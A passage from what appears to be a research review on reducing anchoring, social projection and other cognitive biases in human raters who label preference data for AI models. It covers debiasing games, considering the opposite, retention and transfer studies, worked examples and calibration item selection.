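But the mistakes they do make would look more like the adviser's. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right on 75% of trials. When people received richer advice, the share of correct advice they followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. They became more willing to follow the AI without getting better at telling when it was wrong. If every override of wrong advice led to a right answer, overall accuracy would have risen from about 62% to 67%. But the share of people's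 errors that came from following the AI would also have risen, from about 37% to 49%, which a developer who checked only accuracy would miss.

People also give more weight to advice that seems better. Bailey and colleagues found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. People who believe that an AI is an expert may already give its advice almost as much weight as they would under the averaging rule, even if the advice is poor.

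*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. People with access were more confident and more often wrong than people without it. Paying them for accuracy helped somewhat, but they still said "I don't know" far less often. The equivalent in preference labelling would be a rater who stops marking close pairs as ties because the AI always picks one response.

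The average weight raters give to advice can't show whether training has made them better judges of advice or just more compliant. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a more informative measure. It takes the cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's recommendation and calculates how often the person accepts the recommendation when it is right and when it is wrong. Good training should raise acceptance of right recommendations without raising acceptance of wrong ones. For subjective labels, a developer would first have to decide what counts as a wrong recommendation, for example by asking first-time buyers which mortgage answer they prefer.

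## Warnings, explanations, feedback and considering the opposite

The debiasing game gave players and observers several kinds of help at once. A scheme from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff separates four things that debiasing training can include:

- A warning. The rater reads that a score displayed beside an answer can influence their own score.
- The direction of the bias. The rater also learns that their score will probably end up too close to the displayed one.
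- Feedback. The rater scores some answers, then sees how far the displayed scores moved them.
- Coaching. The rater gets feedback repeatedly, with practice and with techniques for avoiding the bias.

*Debiasing* (Fischhoff, 1982) reviewed attempts to reduce hindsight bias and overconfidence, so evidence on anchoring and social projection has to come from other studies.

### Warnings and explanations

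Warnings do little to reduce the effect of anchors that people are given. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) describes experiments in which Timothy Wilson and others told people that an anchor might distort their estimates, and in which direction. The warnings did not reduce anchoring, and neither did telling people to correct for the anchor or offering a prize for the best estimate.

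People can know the direction of a bias without knowing its size. A rater who has seen a colleague's score of 6 may accept that it raised their own score, but they can't tell whether they would otherwise have given a 5 or a 3.

Explanations of social projection have a similar record. In Krueger and Clement's study of personality statements, some students first learned about the false consensus effect, some received feedback on how many people really agreed with the statements, and some had both. All three groups still projected too much.

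### A game and a video, up to three months later

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two combinations of Fischhoff's strategies. One was a 30-minute video of explanations and suggested techniques, and the other was an hour-long game that added personal feedback and practice.

The researchers ran two experiments in Pittsburgh, each with its own game and video. The first covered the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than one's peers), confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character when the situation explains it better). In this experiment, 160 people played the game and 83 watched the video, and 196 of them took another test online eight weeks later. The second covered anchoring, social projection and representativeness (judging how likely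 something is by how typical it looks). Here, 156 people played the game and 82 watched the video, and 192 of them took another test after twelve weeks. Yoon and colleagues later used the second experiment's game and video in their study of observers.

The table shows how much each bias fell from its level before training. The effect sizes compare the same people at different times, so they correspond to dz.

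| Bias | Game, same day | Game, 8 or 12 weeks later | Video, same day | Video, 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Social projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

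For anchoring, the game was no better than the video at either time, so feedback and practice seem to have added little. The video's success is harder to explain, since warnings alone had failed in Wilson's experiments. The video may have worked because of its techniques, such as considering a different anchor, but the researchers did not test them separately.

For social projection, the game worked better than the video both times. Twelve weeks later, the video's effect was only about one standard error from zero. Feedback and practice therefore seem to matter more for projection than for anchoring, but the game also lasted twice as long and taught rules of logic and statistics, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. The game's effect on projection had halved after twelve weeks, while its effect on anchoring had barely changed. A developer who trained raters once might need to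 repeat the part about projection.

Neither experiment had an untrained group. Practice with the tests probably does not explain the immediate improvement, because people who only took a break in the later study by Yoon and colleagues did not improve. The results after eight or twelve weeks have no such check. About a fifth of participants dropped out before the last test, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious. The anchoring and projection tests appear to come from the same set of questions that Yoon and colleagues used, so participants who over-corrected could have scored well here too.

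The first experiment gives some reason to think that people learned more than how to answer particular kinds of question. The game taught players to avoid three forms of confirmation bias, but the tests covered six. On the day of training, players improved as much on the three untaught forms (0.79) as on the three taught ones (0.78), and they were still better at the untaught ones eight weeks later (0.65). Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) also found evidence of benefits outside the laboratory, where trained people were 29% less likely to choose an inferior solution to a case because it confirmed their hypothesis.

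People forgot the definitions faster than they lost the training's benefit against anchoring. In the second experiment, people who watched the video scored 39 out of 100 on recognising biases before training, 74 just afterwards and 52 twelve weeks later. Over those twelve weeks, the video's effect on anchoring fell only from 0.80 to 0.66.

### Considering the opposite

Some techniques in such training are versions of "consider the opposite", in which people look for reasons their first impression might be wrong. For example, someone reading a study that supports their political views might ask what they would think of its methods if the results had contradicted those views.

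Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this strategy in two experiments, one on how people interpret new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One likely reason is that people who interpret evidence unfairly often think they are already being fair, so they don't know what to change.

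To use the strategy against an anchor, a person has to:

1. notice the value that might be influencing them;
2. think of specific reasons why that value could be wrong;
3. make their own estimate only after doing so.

Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson tested considering the opposite in a 1999 study that Mussweiler and colleagues describe. Participants said whether the probability that a Republican would win the next US presidential election was above or below the last two digits of their social security number, then estimated the probability. Before estimating, some gave a reason why a Republican would win, some gave a reason why a Republican would not, and the rest gave no reason. The digits had a significant effect on the estimates of people who gave no reason or a reason that agreed with the anchor, but not on the estimates of people whose reason went against it.

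The reason has to count against the anchor, whether or not it favors the candidate. A reason why a Republican would lose counts against an anchor of 80% but supports an anchor of 20%.

Mussweiler and colleagues tested considering the opposite on 60 car mechanics and dealers at work. An experimenter brought each of them a ten-year-old Opel and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. An independent expert had said that a dealer would pay about 3,300 German marks for the car and sell it for about 4,500. The experimenter told some participants that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks and told others 5,000, then asked them to estimate its value. Half the participants gave reasons why his figure might be wrong before making their estimates, and this reduced the figure's influence.

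Politeness could explain part of this result. A mechanic might hesitate to tell a potential customer that his car is worth much less than he thinks, and a request for objections makes it easier to disagree. Politeness doesn't explain Chapman and Johnson's result, because their anchor was the last two digits of each participant's own social security number, and rejecting it couldn't offend anyone. But raters might go along with a developer's AI judge out of politeness, and asking for objections could make it easier for them to disagree too.

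In a second experiment, Mussweiler and colleagues found that the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive. This suggests that considering the opposite shifts the estimate the other way rather than stopping the anchor from having an effect. Suppose a colleague's score raises a rater's score by 2 points and thinking of objections lowers it by 1. The rater's score would still be 1 point too high. If the colleague's score had no influence, the same objections would leave the rater's score 1 point too low.

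### An instruction for raters

Before raters submit a choice, a developer could ask them to answer in one sentence, "What is the best reason a first-time buyer might prefer the answer you are about to reject?" A rater about to choose the page-long mortgage answer might write that the plain one takes a minute to read and leaves out nothing a buyer needs. They could then change or keep their choice.

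The instruction to consider the opposite makes raters argue against their own inclination, even when that inclination already goes against the anchor. If an AI judge recommends the page-long answer B and the rater has resisted the recommendation, the instruction makes them think of reasons for B, which is what the anchor would have led them to do.

Suppose that 62% of raters would choose the plain answer A without a recommendation, that recommending B reduces this to 43%, and that one in ten raters who write a reason against their choice changes their mind. Of every 100 raters, an average of 5.7 would then switch from B to A and 4.3 from A to B, so A's share would rise only to about 44%. If the instruction asked for a reason against the recommended answer instead, only raters leaning towards B would have to argue against their own choice, and A's share would rise to about 49%. However, this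 instruction would also lead some raters to reject correct recommendations.

Without a recommendation, the first instruction would reduce A's share from 62% to about 60%. If raters are equally likely to switch whether they chose the better or the worse answer, the instruction moves every share towards 50%. That helps on pairs where a bias has put the worse answer ahead and does harm on the rest. To be useful in general, the instruction has to change the minds of mistaken raters more often than it changes the minds of raters who were right.

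Raters may also do a poor job of arguing against their own choice. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer examining arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them to be weaker. A rater could write down a reason for the other answer and immediately think of objections to it. This may be less of a problem for a choice between two answers about mortgages than for a belief someone has held for years. No known trial has tested either instruction on preference labels.

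### Arguments for both answers

In research on AI oversight, Recchia and colleagues ran the closest test of considering the opposite, but their participants read opposing arguments rather than having to think of them. Their method therefore resembles Lord and colleagues' use of materials that made the opposite more noticeable.

In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer and a probability that it was right, then questioned an AI model, GPT-3.5, and answered again. The researchers had told them that the AI was usually correct, and when asked directly, it answered three of the four questions correctly. Before the conversation, half the participants read two AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer.

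The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. People who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who did not and 75% for the AI alone. But people who read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer. The odds they gave it typically rose about threefold, against fivefold in the other group. They were also more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, with no matching loss on those it got right.

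That is the pattern a developer would want, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the overall result. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and each person saw only one question that the AI got wrong. People who read both arguments also gave somewhat less accurate probabilities overall (Brier score 0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better). Recchia and colleagues point out that the other group trusted the AI more, and the AI was usually right.

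The second study gave people more time and a different kind of help. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to research, intended to help them check the answer. The list did not help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead to useful research.

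After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. A rater who checks that the repayment formula is correct could become more confident that the page-long answer is better, even though a first-time buyer may not want the formula. Extra time for checking may therefore help less than asking raters specifically to look for reasons against the answer.

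### Imagining what other people want

The equivalent advice for social projection is to put yourself in the other person's place. *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), by Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, reports 25 experiments on whether this makes people's judgments of others more accurate. Participants judged, for example, what someone was feeling from their face, whether a person was lying, or which activities their spouse would enjoy. Most people expected perspective-taking to help.

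In the experiments, taking the other person's perspective did not consistently make people more accurate, and overall accuracy fell slightly if it changed at all. People who took the other person's perspective relied less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. In the last experiment, people became more accurate when they talked to the other person and found out what that person thought.

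Reducing projection can make a label worse, as the model of the banker's labels shows. Suppose one mortgage answer includes an example of a monthly payment. First-time buyers prefer it to an answer without one by a reward gap of 1, and the banker prefers it by 2. But the banker wrongly believes that numbers confuse buyers, and so thinks they prefer the other answer by 1. If the banker gives equal weight to this belief and to their own taste, the reported gap is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and the banker chooses the better answer 62% of the time. If the banker sets their own taste aside, the reported gap is −1, and the banker chooses the better answer only 27% of the time.

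Asking raters to imagine a first-time buyer is therefore risky if they know little about first-time buyers. Showing them which answers real buyers chose, and why, would correct false beliefs about what buyers want, which perspective-taking alone does not do. Raters might still give their own taste too much weight, as Krueger and Clement's students did even after learning how 20 other people had decided.

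### Matching the remedy to the cause

Fischhoff compares debiasing to destructive testing, in which engineers push a design past its limits to learn when it fails and why it otherwise works. If a remedy removes a bias, that may reveal something about the cause. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) build on his distinction between biases that come from the person and those that come from the task. Training makes most sense when the task is hard to change and the person lacks a skill or knowledge.

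Larrick (2004) concludes in *Debiasing* that incentives and accountability have limited success unless people already have the skills to do better. Morewedge and colleagues add that incentives can make a bias worse if people respond by using a bad method of correction more vigorously. For instance, a bonus for accuracy might lead the banker to check the repayment formula more carefully.

Making people adjust further from an anchor helps only if they adjust too little. They seem to do so from starting values they supply themselves, and Epley and Gilovich found that warnings worked in that case. This seems less true of anchors that come from outside, since people in Wilson's experiments who knew the direction of the bias could have adjusted further but were no less anchored.

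Mussweiler and colleagues tested considering the opposite because, under their theory of selective accessibility, anchoring results from the reasons that come to mind. The strategy's success doesn't prove the theory, because a reason why 5,000 marks is too much for an old Opel could also persuade someone who is adjusting down from 5,000 to go lower. A developer can use the strategy without knowing which theory is right, but a remedy for one kind of anchor may not work on another.

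Before choosing a remedy for social projection, a developer can find out more about its cause. They could ask raters which answers they prefer themselves and which they think first-time buyers prefer, then compare the predictions with what buyers actually choose. If raters with different tastes make different errors, each in the direction of their own taste, they are probably giving that taste too much weight, and feedback and practice might help. If they all make the same error whatever their taste, they probably share a false belief about buyers and need information about them. The comparison requires raters whose tastes differ, because in a pool of bankers who all love the formula, projection and a shared false belief would produce the same labels.

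## How the setting of training changes its effect

A remedy that suits the cause of a bias can still fail if people stop using it when the training ends. In the observational learning experiment, participants took the final tests right after training, in the same laboratory and on the same kinds of question. A rater would need to use the training weeks later, while comparing chatbot answers for a developer who may never mention bias. For the laboratory effect to appear in rating work, it has to last (retention) and carry over to a different task (transfer).

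### Laboratory sessions and rating work

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes how the company managed its raters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how closely their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. The contractors then went through onboarding, received written instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room. They ranked four to nine answers for each prompt. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts, an average of roughly 800 per contractor, or at least about 5,000 pairwise comparisons each.

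Studies from 2025 and 2026 gave participants very different workloads. Beck and colleagues' participants checked only ten tables each, Shi and colleagues' raters averaged about 86 judgements each, and Recchia and colleagues' freelancers spent several weeks on 48 questions. Raters for commercial models may work under still different conditions.

The table compares the experiment by Yoon and colleagues with a large rating project like OpenAI's.

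| Feature | Observational learning experiment | Large rating project |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | About an hour, in a three-hour session | Onboarding and instructions, of varying length |
| Delay before the judgements that count | None | Days to months |
| Reminders of the bias | The training had only just ended | None, unless the developer adds them |
| Supervision | A university laboratory, with attention checks | Usually remote, with checks on some labels |
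| Pay | $30 for the session | By the hour, item or project |
| Number of judgements | 41 anchoring and projection questions per test | Up to thousands |
| Similarity to the training | Same kinds of question | Depends on the training material |

The laboratory results also describe only people who were paying attention, because Yoon and colleagues excluded 13 participants who failed the checks.

### A business case with no reminder of bias

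Daniel Kahneman argued that training may teach people to correct a bias when something prompts them, but that the effect will not carry over to ordinary life, where they get no prompt. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested this objection on graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school.

The school offered free training that it said could improve "managerial decision-making ability", and 316 of 318 students volunteered. They signed up for sessions spread over 20 days and played a debiasing game for 80 to 100 minutes. The game, from Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment, covers confirmation bias and two other biases.

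In one of their ordinary classes, the students also had to solve a business case in which each of them headed a motor-racing team and decided whether to race or to withdraw at a significant cost. The potential rewards favoured racing, but the day was cold, and the data showed that the engine was almost certain to fail at that temperature. To see this, students had to compare a graph of races with engine failures to a graph of races without them, which used a different scale. Someone who wanted to race could look at the first graph, find no clear pattern and stop there.

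The case did not appear on the syllabus, and different staff ran the game and the class, so the students had no reason to connect the case with the game. Because of the timetable, some solved the case after playing the game and others before. The researchers left out 26 students who might already have known the case, leaving 182 trained and 108 untrained.

Most of the trained students (58.8%) still chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the untrained ones. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 24. These percentages imply that trained students were 19% less likely to make the wrong choice, which is the figure in the journal's current abstract. The 29% quoted in the previous section comes from the original article.

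After the case, 225 of the students completed questionnaires on the other two biases the game covers. Trained students showed less bias on both, with a d of 0.50 for the bias blind spot and 0.63 for the fundamental attribution error. The effect on the racing case was about 0.33 on the same scale. This effect may have been smaller because the case looked less like the game's exercises, but the three measures concern different biases and their confidence intervals overlap.

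It is less clear how long the benefit lasted. Among students who trained up to 11 days before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who trained 43 to 52 days before. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups, but the second group had only 57 students and did not differ significantly from the untrained students either. The data are consistent with either a lasting effect or one that had largely faded after six or seven weeks.

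The researchers did not randomly assign students to train early or late, so better decision-makers might have chosen earlier sessions. Trained students did score slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking, although the game itself might have caused that. The effect remained when the researchers adjusted for those scores and for grades, gender, work experience and proficiency in English. They also looked only at the 94 students who played the game within three days before or after the case, since these students should have been more alike. Of these, 48.0% of those already trained chose to race, compared with 72.7% of those not yet trained. Each degree programme took the case in its own class, so differences between programmes could also have explained the result, but this check makes that less likely. The study was not preregistered.

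The students' written reasons suggest how the training worked. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07) but not significantly more arguments against it (1.23 compared with 1.08). If raters responded the same way, they would give fewer arguments for their first choice without getting better at finding its faults. But the students may have written these arguments to justify a decision they had already made.

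The study is the best evidence that debiasing training can work without reminders, but it tested for confirmation bias in one decision and did not measure anchoring or social projection. The case also had a right answer, which many preference judgments lack.

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, suggest that the students may have learned only a "trick" of looking for evidence against a hypothesis whenever they have one to test. The students might still remember or interpret information in ways that favour their existing beliefs. Korteling and colleagues also consider the effect too small to be substantial, although they mistake the 19% for the share of students who showed transfer. The actual difference was about 13 students in every 100, which strengthens their point.

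Training that teaches only a trick for one kind of task would be less disappointing to a developer than to a business school, because raters do the same kind of task all day. A habit of asking why a displayed score might be wrong could be useful even if they never applied it to anything else. But it would do harm where the displayed scores are usually right.

### Reviews and the Sirius games

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that tested whether the effects of debiasing training lasted at least two weeks or transferred to a realistic task unlike the training. Of the 52 studies they screened, 12 qualified, with a total of 17 experiments. All 12 tested retention, but only the one at HEC Paris properly tested transfer. The review concludes that there is not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions, but it includes too few tests of transfer to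 show that transfer usually fails.

Six of the experiments covered anchoring and four covered social projection. Korteling and colleagues draw no conclusion about anchoring because the questionnaires were too unreliable. That standard seems too strict for experiments that randomly assign people to groups. But Korteling and colleagues also suggest that people may be prone to anchoring in one context and not in another. If so, a person's anchoring score on trivia questions would be a poor guide to how much anchoring affects their ratings of chatbot answers.

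Much of the research on debiasing games comes from Sirius, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency behind the training video that Yoon and colleagues used. Its purpose was to develop games that teach people to recognise and reduce biases that affect intelligence analysis. Several teams built games, and Rhodes and others then compared them in two experiments, which Korteling and colleagues summarise:

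- In the first, with 301 people, all five games and a training video reduced bias immediately. Eight weeks later, four of the games had better results than the video.
- In the second, with 325 people, two of three games did better than the video at first. Twelve weeks later, none did.

Rhodes and others combined the scores for several biases, so their results do not show how anchoring or projection changed separately. Some of their participants watched a video unrelated to bias and were less biased eight weeks later than just after watching it, probably because they had taken the test before. This improvement was smaller than the one from the games, but practice with the test may also explain part of Morewedge and colleagues' follow-up results.

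Clegg and others had 191 people play a game about anchoring, projection and representativeness once, play it twice, 10 to 12 days apart, or watch a video. Playing twice was no better than playing once when people were tested on the day of training, but it was better twelve weeks later. Korteling and colleagues judge it the best of the three methods for reducing projection in the long term. Independent evaluators confirmed the game's main result with their own questions, which its developers had not seen, so players had learned more than the answers to the developers' test.

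In experiments with another Sirius game, playing twice made people more resistant to confirmation bias than playing once, but not to the fundamental attribution error. For the bias blind spot, the advantage of playing twice had disappeared after eight weeks.

Combining methods may matter more for anchoring. In an experiment by Lee and others with 301 people, neither a slideshow nor a game alone reduced anchoring, but the two together did, and the improvement lasted four weeks. Morewedge and colleagues, however, found that a game and a video each reduced anchoring. A developer therefore can't assume that every game or every video will work.

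### Training in classrooms and at work

The effects are smaller in a broader set of studies. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants in educational settings. Across 160 effects from 41 of the trials, the average g was 0.26 (95% CI 0.14 to 0.39). At that size, the average trained student is less biased than about 60% of untrained students. All the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias in their methods, and some unsuccessful trials appear to have gone unpublished. The review also leaves open whether the learning transfers beyond the classroom.

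This average is not directly comparable with the dz values for the observers in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. But those observers watched an expensive, specially developed game, so a developer who gives raters an ordinary lesson should expect a smaller effect.

In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a blog post about the meta-analysis, the researchers report that games worked better than lectures and that people seemed to need immediate feedback on their own decisions. They also found that confirmation bias was "almost impossible to budge through education". That finding is hard to reconcile with the HEC Paris result, which the meta-analysis would have excluded because the students were not randomly assigned.

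Training has also reduced confirmation bias in professionals. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, trained 71 analysts who assess risks such as floods and terrorism for a European government, along with 118 master's students. The training lasted about 40 minutes and combined a scripted explanation with a group exercise, both based on the same racing case. Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, on questions about national risks and on general ones. However, the study had no untrained group and tested participants in the same session, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The analysts were trained at a conference, and the study can't show whether they also did better at work.

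Much longer training may have larger effects. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, Bishop et al. (2026) studied students who practised several rules of reasoning for a semester, including in situations where people often fail to notice that a rule applies. These students were less biased than students in philosophy classes without the training on every rule except the one against the gambler's fallacy. The effects were larger than d = 0.80 and lasted up to 16 months. Few developers would give raters a semester of classes, but raters who stay with a project for months could get a similar amount of practice in short sessions.

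### One session or regular practice

The benefit of a single training session fades over the course of a project. If the effect on projection halves every 12 weeks, about as fast as it faded in Morewedge and colleagues' follow-up, the average benefit of one session over a 24-week project would be about 54% of the initial effect. A second session after 12 weeks would raise this to about 72%, if it restored the full effect. For someone who checks only ten tables, even an hour of training would take longer than the work.

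Paying raters per item could also weaken the effect of training by discouraging them from using what they have learned, although accuracy bonuses have done little to reduce anchoring. If a comparison takes two minutes and thinking of a reason against it takes another 30 seconds, a rater who does both for a fixed rate per item earns 20% less per hour than one who skips the second step. Participants in the laboratory received the same $30 however long they thought about a question. Tiredness and stress, the subject of the rater-state hypothesis, might also make raters less likely to use a technique that takes effort, although no one has tested this.

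Rating work is a better setting for training than ordinary life in two respects. The developer knows exactly what its raters will do, and it can build the training from real prompts and answers. A business school can't predict which decisions its graduates will face, so its training has to transfer to unfamiliar tasks. Rater training only has to carry over to new items of the same kind, which Korteling and colleagues call "near transfer." They excluded six studies of near transfer from their review, so their doubts about transfer apply less to rater training than to a detective game.

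The developer also controls the rater's screen and can put reminders on it. Kahneman's objection is weaker when someone can prompt people as they decide. A reminder to use a practised technique might work better than the bare warnings that failed to reduce anchoring, but raters could also start clicking past it after the first hundred items.

Raters make many similar judgements, which could make feedback on their bias much more precise. Suppose the software shows a rater 250 answers, each with a randomly assigned high or low score beside it, and the rater's own scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between the rater's average scores for the high-score and low-score halves would have a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the developer could reliably detect a one-point shift toward the displayed scores and tell the rater. With 18 answers, the number of anchoring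 questions in each laboratory test, the standard error would be about 0.7 points. The developer would have to discard the labels from this exercise to keep the false scores from affecting the reward model. Raters might also notice that the scores were random and ignore them, which would make them look debiased even if they still followed a real colleague's score.

Practice without good feedback could make raters more biased. Many projects check raters by comparing their labels with other raters' or the researchers' labels. If the comparison group shares a bias, these checks reward raters for showing it too. In a pool of bankers who all like the repayment formula, a rater who correctly predicts that first-time buyers want the plain mortgage answer will disagree with the majority and may lose the job.

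## Worked examples and calibration items in labelling work

Developers can also train raters by showing them worked comparisons before they label anything. Labelling instructions often contain a few examples already, so better ones might add little to the cost. But raters might copy the examples instead of learning from them.

### Why worked examples help novices

In 1985, the psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared two ways of learning algebra. Some students solved a series of equations, while others studied a solved equation before each similar one they had to solve. The students who studied worked examples learned faster and then made fewer errors on similar equations, but did no better on equations of a different kind.

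The usual explanation is that novices have no method, so they try one move after another and check whether each brings them closer to the answer. This takes up so much of their attention that they learn little about which move suits which equation. With a worked example they don't have to search, but they still have to think about the steps. Alexander Renkl, who studies learning from examples, found that people who explained the steps to themselves learned more than people who read passively.

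A worked example includes the steps of a decision, which someone watching a person decide often has to infer, as the viewers of Yoon and colleagues' averaging video did. But watching also lets the observer see hesitation, mistakes and corrections. Printed solutions usually leave these out, though an author can include them.

Lara van Peppen, Tamara van Gog and colleagues have used worked examples to teach unbiased reasoning, such as not accepting an argument as valid just because its conclusion is believable. In experiments published in 2021, novices learned more from worked examples than from practice problems. In another experiment published that year, all the students were first taught how to avoid biases. One group then solved practice problems, while the other three studied correct examples, faulty examples or both. All four groups improved, but no format produced more improvement than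 the others or helped students more with unfamiliar kinds of task.

A developer therefore can't assume that adding faulty examples will help, or that what raters learn will carry over to new tasks. These experiments also used problems whose answers can be worked out with logic or probability, and did not test anchoring or social projection.

### Examples, practice and checking other people's work

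Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, compared several kinds of training for crowdworkers. Workers had to answer difficult questions by searching the web, usually several times per question, and write down each step. The researchers assigned 1,872 people in rotation to five groups. Four groups received training based on the same two questions, and then all five groups were given the same five test questions.

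| Training | Test answers correct | Completed at least one test question | Training payment per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 53% | $0 |
| Answering two questions | 54% | 25% | $2.43 |
| Answering two questions, then seeing expert solutions | 51% | 26% | $2.44 |
| Reading two expert solutions | 61% | 52% | $0.20 |
| Checking two other workers' solutions | 55% | 44% | $1.00 |

Reading expert solutions worked best and cost least, not counting the cost of writing them. Among people who finished all five test questions, those who had read the solutions scored 0.42 standard deviations higher than those with no training. This comparison is also the fairest, because the two groups had almost the same dropout rate. In the two groups that had to answer extra questions, only about a quarter of people completed a test question. Those who stayed were probably more persistent than average,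 yet they still did worse than people who had read the solutions.

Answering the questions and then seeing the expert solutions helped surprisingly little. People in this group were the least likely to make the common mistake of submitting an intermediate result as the final answer. Doroudi and colleagues suggest that they looked at the expert solution only to see where they had gone wrong and ignored the method. If raters behave the same way, telling them the right answer after each practice item may correct particular mistakes without teaching them how to judge the next pair.

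Checking other workers' solutions was also better than no training, and not significantly different from reading expert solutions. In a second experiment, the researchers had people check a short solution and then a long one. These workers answered 59% of the test questions correctly, the same as workers who read expert solutions. A subgroup of 34 people who had checked longer solutions reached 69%, but the researchers defined this subgroup after the experiment. Solutions with wrong answers did not seem to be worse for training than solutions with right ones. Longer solutions were associated with better results, perhaps because they showed more of the method.

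Web searches have right answers, so research on more subjective work is closer to preference labelling. *Reviewing versus Doing* (Zhu, Dow and colleagues, 2014) compared reviewing other workers' output with doing more tasks as ways of training workers. According to Doroudi and colleagues, the tasks were subjective, such as brainstorming new ideas, and reviewing was the more effective training. Raters already review outputs as their job, so the equivalent training for them would be reviewing another rater's judgement and the reasons for it.

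The quality of the examples matters too. In *Not Everyone Writes Good Examples but Good Examples Can Come from Anywhere*, Doroudi, Kamar and Brunskill asked crowdworkers to write reviews comparing pairs of similar products. Showing them one or two randomly chosen reviews by other workers did not significantly improve the reviews they wrote. A developer who picks old labels at random to use as training examples may therefore gain nothing.

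Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues, in *Learning from the Crowd*, tested what people learn from seeing others' answers. The 240 crowdworkers looked at pictures of meals and ticked which nutrients each ingredient contained. They did five meals without help, then ten with feedback, then five more without it. At the start, they got 76% of the boxes right.

Feedback from a dietitian, with explanations, raised workers' accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Seeing how often other workers had given each possible answer raised it by 3 points. Seeing only the most popular answer had no significant effect, and neither did seeing other workers' verdicts on whether an answer was right. The most popular answer was wrong for more than half of the ingredients. For example, avocado contains fibre and fat, but the most popular answer was fibre alone.

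The 3-point gain is weak evidence, because its p-value of 0.02 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing six groups. The gain may also depend on the task. People's usual mistake was to leave out a nutrient, so seeing a range of answers could remind them of what they had missed. A rater choosing between two answers already sees both options but can overlook a reason for choosing one, so showing them other raters' reasons for each choice might help more than showing them how the votes split.

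### Choosing the first items a rater sees

A calibration set takes less work to prepare than a worked example because nobody has to write an explanation. The developer only chooses which items each rater labels first. Toker, Sarne and Schler tested this in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (2024) with 1,640 people in 17 groups. Participants read product reviews one at a time and scored how positive each reviewer was, from 1 to 5, and could not go back to change a score.

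A person's error was the average distance between their scores and reference scores. Each reference score was the average given by more than 120 other people who had seen the reviews in random order. Without calibration, people's error was 19% higher on the first five reviews than on the last five, and it was still falling after 15 reviews.

People who began with three very positive reviews gave later reviews lower scores on average, and people who began with two very negative ones gave higher scores. Toker and colleagues call this anchoring, but it is a contrast effect, because the scores moved away from the opening reviews. Contrast may also explain some of the shifts that Mathur and colleagues found. A developer who expects scores to move towards the first items could therefore correct in the wrong direction.

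To choose a calibration set, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a person's later error would be above or below the median. The model used features of the first three reviews, such as their length, their reference scores and how much people disagreed about them. From it, the researchers drew five rules:

1. The first review should not be among the most negative 20%.
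2. It should not be among the most positive 20% either.
3. The second review should be among the most negative 20%.
4. The third should have a reference score of about 3.
5. People should mostly agree about the second and third.

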